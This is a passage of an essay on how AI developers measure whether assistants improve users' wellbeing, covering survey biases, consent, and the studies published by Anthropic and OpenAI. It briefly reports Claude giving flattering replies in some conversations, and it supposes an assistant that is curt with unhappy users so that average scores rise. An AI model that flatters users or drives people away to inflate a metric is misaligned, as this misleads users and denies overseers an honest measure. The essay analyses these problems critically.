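A similar change of standard may already affect survey answers. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's survey, people who said they had lost a skill since they began using AI rated their own capabilities no lower than others did. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI's help among their own capabilities. That could be reasonable, as with a calculator. But a company that tracked only the capability score wouldn't learn that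 people had lost skills.

Averages can also rise because unhappy people leave. If 90% of users rate their lives at 70 and 10% at 30, the average is 66. An assistant that was slightly curt with the unhappiest tenth might drive them away and raise the average to 70 without improving anyone's life.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on online platforms. Past experiments may show that use at seven days predicts use at 60 days, but this stops being true once a team starts sending a notification every seven days. The best protection is to keep some measures out of training, so that they remain an independent check, and to keep contacting people who have left.

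### What it costs to find out

To learn whether the employee applied for another job, a developer has to ask her or search her conversations. Doing so for every user would create a large record of users' marriages, drinking and despair, including details about managers and sisters who never agreed to be included. A paid panel of a few thousand volunteers would answer most of the same questions at much less risk, though volunteers differ from other users.

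Consent matters most when people are in distress, but it is hard to get then. They shouldn't have to read a form, and if they are desperate they may agree to anything. Researchers can instead ask for consent when people are not in distress, remind them every few months and let them withdraw. They should also tell participants that the assistant's manner may vary, since an experiment that secretly gave some people less comfort would be hard to defend.

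Results may also arrive after the company has replaced the model. HuffPost Greece reports that Claude gave flattering replies in 8% of women's conversations in Anthropic's spring data and 1% by September, so people who answered both surveys were probably using a noticeably different assistant by the end. A company can keep some users on the old version, but they may then miss safety improvements. Slow studies are more useful for learning lessons that carry over between models, such as whether asking about the transfer helps, than for approving a particular release.

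The most personal harm is to people who wanted comfort and didn't get it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for comfort at night are caught in a cycle like the man's. A detector correctly flags 40 of them, but also flags 95 of the other 950. About seven in ten flagged users would then be people like the widow. Refusing comfort to everyone flagged would do them a good deal of harm, while comforting them and then asking one gentle question would do much less. The more comfort the assistant withholds, the more certain the developer should therefore be that a flag is correct.

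### What developers promise and what they publish

OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent, and it has promised to work on a better measure. In September 2025, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that a council of experts would help it "define and measure well-being". *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names the members and mentions early discussions of what wellbeing consists of, but doesn't define it. The council advises OpenAI, which makes the decisions.

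Its influence has been limited in at least one case. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in January 2026 members unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT, partly because erotic chats could foster unhealthy dependency. OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead. It postponed the launch in March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

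OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) describes a planned feature that would alert a trusted contact when an adult user may need support, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gives no results on whether users are doing better or worse. It also describes a California court's decision to coordinate several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. Records of which users deteriorated could become evidence in such cases, so any company has a reason not to collect them.

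OpenAI publishes figures on ChatGPT's behaviour, including how often its replies in OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations fall short of what the company wants. In October 2026 it released its first data on teenagers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that they paused or stopped within five minutes after nearly half of break reminders. These figures measure engagement, although the company now presents low numbers as good. On wellbeing itself, OpenAI has published its early research with MIT, including the month-long trial. It has also offered up to $2 million for outside studies of AI and mental health, and OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* reports more than 1,000 applications.

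Independent tests of replies suggest that assistants are weak at supporting users' own learning and agency. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that ten models were commonly poor at this but commonly good at emotional support. One would expect this combination from idiot compassion, though the users in these tests were simulated.

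Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), released on 2 December, describes a survey of about 2,000 Claude users that the company matched with their usage data. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that 2,192 people answered in March and 624 of them answered again in September. In March, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same share as in the general population. Life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge didn't clearly change over the six months, but people's confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24.

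Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with wellbeing. People who said they used AI deliberately and felt in control of it reported higher wellbeing, most of all in self-knowledge, where Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.36. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, and someone who thinks she knows herself well will probably also describe her habits as deliberate, so the correlation is weak evidence that deliberate use improves wellbeing.

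Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists further limits, most of which the company acknowledges. The participants were paid volunteers, many of them heavy users, and there was no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. People who had cut down on Claude were less likely to answer the second survey. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall in young people's confidence, and many young people start a course or a job in September.

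Anthropic plans to study young people, including some who don't use Claude, and to pilot a scheme that gives outside researchers access to usage data with privacy safeguards. It is also testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want it to respond to them, which Claude then remembers. On a calm Saturday, the employee could use it to ask Claude to offer comfort on Sunday nights and to bring up the transfer once a month. If Anthropic offers the feature to a random half of its volunteers and follows everyone for a year, it could find out whether people who choose in advance how much Claude challenges them end up better off.
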